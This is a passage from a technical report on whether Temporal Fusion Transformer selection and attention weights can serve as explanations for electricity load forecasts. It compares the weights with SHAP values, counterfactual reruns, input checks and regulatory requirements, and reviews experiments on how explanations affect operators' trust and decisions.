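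Uncertainty also bears directly on what the operator should do. Suppose preventing an overload costs €10,000, and an overload that nobody prevents causes €500,000 of damage. If $p$ is the probability of an overload, acting is worthwhile when

$$p \times 500{,}000 > 10{,}000, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.02$$

The operator should therefore act whenever the 0.98 quantile of the load forecast exceeds the limit. The standard TFT forecasts only the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, so it would need an additional quantile to support this decision. The decision does not depend on the selection or attention weights.

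The operator can also check a forecast's stated uncertainty against what happened. Kok and colleagues suggest counting how often the load falls between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, which should be 95% of the time. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so the load should fall outside this range in about 1,750 of them. The operator also needs to break the count down by season, weather and type of site, because the total can be correct even when the range is far too narrow on windy days.

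This test alone is too easy to pass. A model that gives the same very wide range every day could contain the load 95% of the time and still be useless for planning. Kok and colleagues therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the load is at most $x$, $y$ is the actual load, and $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ equals 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and a narrow range scores better than a wide one if both are centred on the actual load. TFT is trained to minimise quantile loss, and the CRPS is twice the average of that loss over all quantile levels between 0 and 1.

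In an early trial at five types of grid site, Kok and colleagues compared xgboost with the linear model gblinear. The two models had about the same average error, but gblinear had the better CRPS, which an operator who looked only at average error would have missed. The team describes the results as provisional and plans to publish full test reports by May 2028.

Validation has limits too. Tests on past data cover only conditions that have already occurred, and Ofgem considers it difficult and perhaps impossible to determine the overall uncertainty of an AI component. Error figures also don't show when two similarly accurate models rely on different inputs, as Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS did, and they do little to explain to a battery owner why the operator paid a competitor.

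Some methods both explain a model and expose its weaknesses. To find a model's worst-case performance, Kok and colleagues suggest searching for small changes in the inputs that greatly change the forecast. They note that machine-learning researchers call the result a counterfactual explanation. An operator who changes the holiday flag and sees the forecast fall by 800 MW learns something about the model's reasons and its weaknesses that the flag's selection weight would not show.

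### Whether the weights would be enough

None of these documents names variable selection or attention weights as a sufficient explanation. Comparing what each document asks for with what the weights provide gives a fairly clear answer:

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for | What the weights lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | interpretable output, accuracy figures, human oversight | accuracy, signs of likely failure |
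| Ofgem's guidance | good practice | factors behind a prediction, in proportion to risk | direction and size of each factor's effect |
| Ofgem's AI Reg Lab | participants' views | rationale, confidence, uncertainty, audit trail | confidence, uncertainty |
| ERCOT's presentation | one operator's position | explanations that match how the system works | evidence of faithfulness |
| Kok and colleagues' framework | research draft | checks for sensitivity to irrelevant inputs, and nine other parts | a measure of sensitivity |

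Ofgem's guidance is the most permissive about using variable selection and attention weights as explanations. A company with a low-risk forecast could present an importance chart from a Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) as its account of the "factors influencing predictions", and the guidance does not expressly require it to prove that the chart is faithful to the model. But the guidance also lists what people might need to know about a system, including what it would have decided under different scenarios. An operator can find this out by rerunning the model with other inputs, but not from the weights.

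ERCOT's position is harder to satisfy. Tirupati and Fu cite four principles of explainable AI from NIST, the American standards agency. One is that an explanation should correctly reflect the system's actual process, which is essentially faithfulness. Another is that the system should detect when it lacks the data or confidence to give a reliable result. TFT's weights have done poorly in tests of faithfulness. Its closest match to the other principle is a measure of how far today's attention pattern is from the usual one, but nobody has shown that this distance gives a dependable warning.

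Kok and colleagues suggest using LIME or SHAP to check whether a model responds to physically irrelevant inputs. TFT's weights are unsuited to this check because TFT gives some weight even to inputs of pure noise. An inspector who relied on the weights might reject a sound model or, after seeing many such charts, ignore a real fault. Kok and colleagues also propose using simulated data to check whether explanation methods give sensible results, and in a test of that kind TFT's charts did not match the known influences.

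Under the AI Act, publishing the weights could create a risk for the provider. Suppose a water company designated as a critical entity buys a TFT that predicts sewage overflows affecting its drinking water. Under the draft guidelines the model would be high-risk, so the provider would have to state its accuracy, but might not have to include the weights. If the provider includes them and the instructions describe them as the reasons for each warning, that description has to be correct, and the provider would need tests on that particular model to support it.

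## What the explanations can and cannot do in daily operation

An engineer in the grid operator's control room has to accept or change the model's midnight forecast for the coming day, sometimes within minutes. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) worked with MISO, which runs the transmission grid across 15 American states. Their paper, *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, says the engineer needs a model that is simple enough to understand, quantifies each input's effect on the forecast at hand, and gives a range of uncertainty that fits the situation. TFT's quantiles provide such a range, but its weights don't quantify any input's effect.

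*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a model with a ranked list of inputs and consider their work finished. But the decision-makers who receive it want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data in all conditions.

### Why tomorrow's peak is higher than today's

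Suppose the model forecast 9.0 GW for 18:00 today and forecasts a peak of 9.4 GW for 18:00 tomorrow. The engineer wants to know where the extra 400 MW comes from. TFT might give temperature a selection weight of 0.20 on both days. Temperature could still account for the whole increase, because the forecast depends on the temperature itself as well as on its weight. The attention chart might show more weight on last week's cold evenings, which is a hint but doesn't measure how many megawatts the cold adds.

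SHAP values can answer the question with one extra step. They split up the distance between a forecast and a base value, whereas the engineer is comparing two forecasts. If the base value is the same on both days, subtracting one day's SHAP values from the other's splits up the 400 MW exactly. With invented numbers, in MW:

| | Today, 18:00 | Tomorrow, 18:00 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
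| Past load | +400 | +550 | +150 |
| Hour of day | +500 | +500 | 0 |
| Temperature forecast | +100 | +350 | +250 |
| Holiday flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast | 9,000 | 9,400 | +400 |

In the TransnetBW study, the base value for Chronos-2 was the mean load of the previous 48 weeks, which barely changes from one day to the next. For TFT, the operator would need filler data from other days. The engineer should also compare tomorrow's forecast with today's forecast, not with today's actual load. If today's load actually reached 9.1 GW, tomorrow's forecast is only 300 MW higher than that, which is 100 MW less than the difference between the two forecasts. That 100 MW is today's forecasting error, which has no SHAP value.

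It is easy to read too much into the contributions. Hertel and colleagues found that below 15°C, both of their pretrained models reacted to the change in temperature since the day before. Temperature therefore makes a large contribution on the first day of a cold spell. By the third day, its contribution may be close to zero because the past load is already high and the temperature has stopped falling, even though the cold is still making people heat as much as before. *Logic-Based Explanations of Imbalance Price Forecasts using Boosted Trees* (Bottieau, Audemard and colleagues, 2024) cautions that methods such as SHAP offer limited guarantees, and uses explanations based on formal logic instead.

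Triebe and colleagues avoid SHAP by building the forecast as a sum of components for trend, seasonal patterns, recent load, forecast temperature and holidays. In one June week, temperatures of 38°C raised the daytime forecasts, and cooler weather on Sunday lowered them. Load on the Friday had been lower than expected, and the recent-load component carried this over to Saturday's forecast. The engineer can read each of these effects in megawatts from the components. For MISO's 37 utility areas, the average error was 78 MW, against 109 MW for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

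### What a wrong temperature forecast would do

Suppose the engineer suspects that the temperature forecast is 2°C too low. The engineer then needs to compare the model's forecast with the one it would produce for a day that is 2°C warmer. Neither the selection weight of 0.20 nor the SHAP value of +350 MW provides this comparison. The SHAP value compares the forecast with the model's expected output when the temperature is unknown.

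The engineer can get it by adding 2°C to every hour of the temperature forecast, leaving the past week's measured temperatures unchanged, and running the model again. If the peak falls from 9.40 to 9.26 GW, correcting the suspected error lowers the forecast peak by 140 MW. Chronos-2 needs about 66 milliseconds per forecast, so the engineer can easily try several versions, such as 1°C, 4°C, or an error in the evening only. Doubling the 2°C result to estimate the effect of 4°C is less safe, because the response to temperature may not be linear. In the TransnetBW study, the response to changes in sunlight was almost linear, but the response to temperature was much weaker on warm days than on cold ones.

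In an additive model like that of Triebe and colleagues, a new temperature forecast changes only the temperature component. This makes the result easy to follow but, as they acknowledge, also prevents the model from learning a different response to cold on weekends than on weekdays. TFT can learn this difference, but a new temperature may also shift its selection weights, and with them the effect of every other input.

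A rerun shows what the model would forecast, which is useful only if the model has learned the right response to temperature. The operator can test this on past days when the temperature forecast was about 2°C off. Rerunning the model with the measured temperatures should reduce the error on most of them. If it doesn't, the figure of 140 MW deserves little confidence.

### Whether the day is unlike the training data

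Comparing the day's inputs with the training data is more direct than measuring how unusual TFT's attention pattern is. The simplest check is whether each input lies within its range in the training data, but this misses unusual combinations of inputs.

A common measure that takes combinations into account is the Mahalanobis distance. For two inputs, let $z_1$ be the temperature and $z_2$ yesterday's load, both in standard deviations from their winter averages, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The squared distance is

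$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose the correlation between temperature and load is $\rho = -0.8$, because load is usually high when the temperature is low. A cold day with high load ($z_1 = -1.5$, $z_2 = 1.5$) has a $D^2$ of 2.5. A cold day with low load ($z_1 = z_2 = -1.5$) has a $D^2$ of 22.5, although neither value is unusual by itself. The operator can set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of $D^2$ on past winter days, perhaps 9, and accept about one false alarm per winter. After an alarm, the engineer looks for a cause, which might be a closed factory, a long weekend or a broken meter.

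The check fails when the inputs look ordinary but people's behaviour has changed. On the first morning of a pandemic lockdown, the calendar, the temperature and yesterday's load are all normal, but the forecast is wrong because people stay at home. The first sign is a run of errors in the same direction, so the control room also needs to track recent errors. Triebe and colleagues use the same example to argue for separate components. They expect a lockdown to disrupt the weekly pattern but leave the effect of temperature largely unchanged, so an engineer could correct the weekly component without changing the temperature component.

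### Whether to override the forecast

If the model's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles for tomorrow's peak are 9.1 GW and 9.7 GW, an engineer whose own guess is 9.5 GW has no reason to intervene. But the model learned the width of this range from its training data, so the range may be far too narrow on an unfamiliar day. It makes sense to run the input check before relying on the range.

The best reason to override a forecast is knowledge that the model lacks. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, recalls the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts who will go to the cinema. However good the formula is, anyone who knows that a person has broken a leg can do better. But the information must be missing from the model, or the forecaster counts it twice. If a factory closed three days ago, for example, the past load already reflects part of the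 drop.

Signed contributions can show an engineer whether the forecast already accounts for a holiday. If the holiday flag has lowered the forecast by 900 MW, the engineer shouldn't subtract another 900 MW for the holiday. The flag's selection weight doesn't show whether the flag raised or lowered the forecast, or by how many megawatts.

After a hurricane, the engineer needs to know how much load the disconnected parts of the grid would have drawn. Weights on inputs and past hours don't provide this information, because they don't show how much load each place draws. Triebe and colleagues propose forecasting each node, a point where the grid supplies a local area, and adding up the results. The engineer then multiplies the forecast for each damaged node by a factor between 0 and 1. If a node with a forecast of 25 MW is cut off completely, the regional forecast falls by 25 MW. In a test on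 a utility with more than 100 nodes, forecasting the nodes directly gave an average error of about 0.4 MW per node, compared with 7.8 MW for dividing up the regional forecast by historical shares.

### Documented use by grid operators

The Belgian grid operator Elia, which has published more about its forecasting than most operators, forecasts the system imbalance, the gap between generation and consumption before it activates reserves. Elia's *Documentation of the methodology used for the system imbalance forecasts* (2022) calls the future imbalance a key factor in deciding how much reserve to activate. Elia asked for comments on its choice of a linear regression model, among other topics, according to its *Consultation Report* (2021). Its *System Imbalance forecast* (2021) assesses the forecasts separately for storms, large imbalances and outages. Elia's web page *System imbalance forecasts*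 now offers machine-learning forecasts, updated every minute, and warns that they can be far off and do not bind the company.

Elia also took part in the study that comes closest to using TFT's weights in a control room. In *Probabilistic forecasting of power system imbalance using neural network-based ensembles*, Van Gompel, Claessens and Develder (2024) used TFT's variable selection network without the LSTM and attention. Their network processes all 15 time steps of an input together and gives each of 91 inputs a single weight per forecast, so there is no chart of past hours to interpret. They added up the weights within groups of related inputs, then retrained the model without each group in turn. Removing the groups with higher weights generally harmed the forecasts more.

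This is better evidence than most TFT studies provide, and Van Gompel and colleagues modestly concluded that the weights offer "some degree of explainability". They also made the stronger claim that the weights indicate which inputs had the most impact on a particular forecast. Retraining measures the value of a group of inputs over the whole test period, so it can't confirm the weights for one quarter-hour. The final forecast is also the average of 21 networks, and about half of them predict the change in the imbalance instead of its level, so a weight doesn't mean quite the same thing in both kinds of network.

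Van Gompel and colleagues do not report that dispatchers consulted the weights. The model's nine quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, are more useful to a dispatcher. Over the six months of testing, close to the right share of actual values fell below each quantile. Imbalances above 500 MW, the dangerous ones, made up only 1.3% of the period, or roughly 230 quarter-hours, so they hardly affect that overall result. The researchers therefore scored them separately, and their model's CRPS on them was 23.4% better than that of the next best model.

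Other published work is further from daily use. *Power substation load forecasting using interpretable transformer-based temporal fusion neural networks* tested TFT on the past load of a New Zealand company with seven substations. The models for the Palermo building and the American river catchments were also tested on historical data. The additive model for MISO is a proposal, and Triebe and colleagues suggest running it alongside the existing system at first. In *LAF-Net* (Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues, 2026), MISO staff and researchers from a national laboratory use an LSTM and attention to combine the load forecasts that MISO buys from several vendors. In a control room that works this way, an explanation of one vendor's model covers only part of the combined forecast.

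Operators do use GridOptions, an AI tool that suggests plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the decision to them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as among the first of its kind in a grid control room and considers such deployment still at an early stage. None of these accounts documents a dispatcher who based a decision on selection or attention weights.

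The wider literature has the same gap between method and use. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025) reviewed 50 studies from 2020 to 2025. Few tested whether their explanations were robust, and under a quarter reported how much computation the explanations required, which determines whether an engineer can get one before the deadline.

### Extreme weather and days after holidays

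In extreme weather an operator would like the weights to signal that something is wrong. TFT's equations suggest the opposite. Let $x$ be the number of standard deviations by which the temperature lies below its average. As $x$ grows, the vector inside the temperature's GRN, just before the final normalisation, approaches $x\,u + r$, where $u$ and $r$ are fixed. Layer normalisation divides this by the spread of its components, which also grows with $x$. The growth cancels out:

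$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x\,u + r) \;\to\; \mathrm{LayerNorm}(u) \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

If $u = (1, 0, -1)$ and $r = (-0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and we ignore the learned gains and offsets, the first component of the result is 0.46 at one standard deviation, 0.98 at three and 1.09 at five. Moving from three to five changes it only about a fifth as much as moving from one to three.

The GRN that computes the selection scores ends with the same normalisation, so the weights level off too. A record cold spell can therefore produce nearly the same weights as an ordinary hard frost, and they still sum to 1. The model's response to temperature also levels off, although rising past load may partly offset this after the first day. The temperature at which this starts depends on the trained model. An operator can find it by feeding the model temperatures of −10, −15, −20 and −25°C and plotting the forecasts.

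Real demand may rise more steeply as temperatures become more extreme. In *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) describe the relation between temperature and demand in Texas as a curve made of parabolas, so doubling the distance from the mildest temperature quadruples the additional load. They build this curve into their model's training loss and use SHAP afterwards to interpret the result. Of the two, only the curve can improve a forecast for record cold, because SHAP describes the model's output without changing it.

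A forecast can also be wrong on a day when the weather is ordinary and the model's explanation looks sensible. In Baden-Württemberg, 6 January is a public holiday, and in 2025 the 7th was the first working day after the long Christmas break. Chronos-2 forecast too little load for the 7th. Its SHAP values showed that the holiday flag raised the forecast, as it should after a holiday, and that the previous day's low load lowered it. An engineer who saw this explanation at midnight would have had no reason to question the forecast.

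Hertel and colleagues found the same pattern for 2 May, which also followed a holiday but is not among the difficult days they list. Because the explanations for the two days looked alike, they gave no warning that the 7 January forecast would fail. Afterwards, the SHAP values for 7 January were useful for improving the model, because they pointed to the previous day's load as the input that led to the error. Hertel and colleagues suggest adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays.

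### Faulty sensors and retrained models

Suppose the temperature feed gets stuck at 4°C in the evening while the real temperature falls to −4°C, so the model forecasts too little load. Temperature keeps its usual selection weight of 0.20, and its SHAP value of, say, +50 MW correctly describes how the model used the wrong reading. Any explanation computed from the model's inputs carries over the errors in them.

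Simple checks on the data work better, such as an alarm when a reading hasn't changed for three hours, or a comparison with a second weather station. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, an Idaho National Laboratory guide for grid operators, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) recommend considering systems that monitor input quality, delays, the distribution of outputs and model drift. They also ask how the system will fall back to a safe state, such as a fixed rule, when its output can't be trusted.

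To decide whether to fall back on a fixed rule, the engineer can rerun the model with the second station's readings in place of the frozen ones. If the forecast moves by 30 MW, the fault is harmless, but if it moves by 600 MW and the second station is unreliable too, a fixed rule may be safer. One such rule repeats the load of the last day of the same type (working day, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday). Its average error for TransnetBW was 326 MW, about twice that of Chronos-2, so it is tolerable for one night but poor for daily use.

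Retraining alone can change the importance chart overnight, as described earlier, and adding an input makes a change even more likely. Van Gompel and colleagues developed a procedure for adding inputs that have only a few months of history. They first train the model with the new input set to zero. Then they hold fixed the networks that process the old inputs and the layer that produces the forecast, and train the rest of the model, including the part that sets the inputs' weights, on recent data. In a trial, four months of data were enough to achieve more than half of the possible improvement. After such an update, every old input can have a new weight even though the model processes it as before.

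An alarm such as "temperature below 0.10" is therefore valid only for the model version it was set on. Before switching versions, the operator can run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks, then decide whether to switch based on their errors and their responses to changed inputs. If the new model responds twice as strongly to temperature as the old one, someone should find out why, even if the chart looks the same.

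### Experiments on trust and decisions

An explanation can make people trust a forecast more without helping them to make better decisions, and several experiments separate the two. In Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, 57 people with some knowledge of AI checked 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only its verdict. A second had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs, and a third could ask a chatbot for the same information. The average results were:

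| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Kept a correct first decision when the AI was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Explanations improved accuracy, but most of the gain could have come from people deferring to an AI that was usually right. A person who always agreed with the AI would have scored 0.70, about the same as the chatbot group and slightly below the dashboard group. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations gave up correct decisions more often than people who saw none. With 19 people per group and six wrong alerts, the exact rates are uncertain. The pattern is still worrying for a control room, where forecasts are good on most days and the engineer's judgement matters on the days they are not.

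*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested importance scores, the kind of explanation closest to TFT's charts. In the study, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI and were randomly given no explanation, importance scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. For a load forecast, a point counterfactual might be that the peak would exceed 10 GW if the temperature were −6°C. An interval counterfactual would give a range of temperatures, such as −9 to −6°C.

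Only the people with interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than those without an explanation. They also chose to rely on the AI more often, which was sensible here because people tended to make larger errors on their own. Importance scores had no significant effect on either outcome. But the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the experiment does not establish that intervals are better than importance scores. No explanation helped people predict what the AI would do for a new house, which an engineer needs to do to anticipate a bad forecast. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten facts about a house, people with interval counterfactuals no longer relied on the AI significantly more often.

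Feddersen's own experiment is the closest to a dispatcher's task. About 230 online participants, selected because they worked or wanted to work in management or sales, reviewed two-week sales forecasts for three food products. They could change the forecasts and earned a bonus for improving them. One group saw only the forecast. A second group also saw it broken down into a general level, weekly and yearly patterns, and events. A third group saw the same breakdown and could edit its components.

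Seeing the components reduced harmful adjustments. Editing them led to the worst adjustments, and people were most satisfied when they saw no components. An operator that chose its software by staff preference would therefore have picked a version with worse results. However, Feddersen had dropped scenarios with additional market information because people in a trial run felt overwhelmed, so the participants had little information that was not already in the model. An engineer who has just heard about a factory closure is better able to improve a forecast. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) also cites earlier studies in which people did considerably better when they worked on one component at a time, so training or a simpler screen might change the result.

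There is less evidence from energy companies. *Explainability Requirements for Time Series Forecasts* describes a study with 23 participants at a medium-sized German company. Decision trees and charts of input importance helped them understand forecasts, but people who understand a forecast may not correct it well. Across all fields, some studies have found that explanations improve decisions, while others have found that they make no difference or do harm. Because of these mixed results, Haag conducted a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*.

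### A record for one forecast

A written record lets staff check later whether the explanations and overrides were any good. The invented example below continues with the forecast for 18:00 tomorrow. The engineer lowers the forecast from 9.40 to 9.25 GW after hearing that a large factory will stay closed, which should reduce the load by 150 MW.

| What to log | Which check to run | What the entry may be cited for |
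|---|---|---|
| Model version, training period, all inputs as received at midnight | Does a rerun give 9.40 GW again? | which model made the forecast, from which data |
| Median 9.40 GW, 0.1 quantile 9.10, 0.9 quantile 9.70 | How often did the load stay within this range on similar evenings? | the expected load and its uncertainty |
| $D^2$ = 2.5, threshold 9 | Do two weather stations agree? Are recent errors normal? | inputs similar to the training data |
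| SHAP differences from today: temperature +250 MW, past load +150 MW | Do they add up to 400 MW? | how this model arrived at the increase |
| Rerun with 2°C more: −140 MW | Did such reruns reduce the error on past days? | the model's sensitivity to temperature |
| Selection weight of temperature: 0.20 | Is this usual for this version? | a reason to investigate, if it is unusual |
| Override: −150 MW, factory closed, name and time | Does the past load already include the closure? | the engineer's decision and its grounds |
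| Measured load, added the next day: 9.30 GW | Which was closer, the model or the override? | the accuracy of both |

The model was 100 MW too high and the engineer 50 MW too low, so the override helped. One evening is little evidence, but after a year the operator can compare the model's errors with the engineer's across all overrides and see which reasons for intervening were worth acting on. The operator can do the same for each kind of explanation by recording whether the engineer looked at it before deciding.

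The right-hand column matters most if there is a dispute. The operator can state from this record that its model raised the forecast by 250 MW because of the colder temperature forecast, but not that the cold raised the region's demand by that amount. If the record contained only the selection weight of 0.20, the operator could make neither claim.
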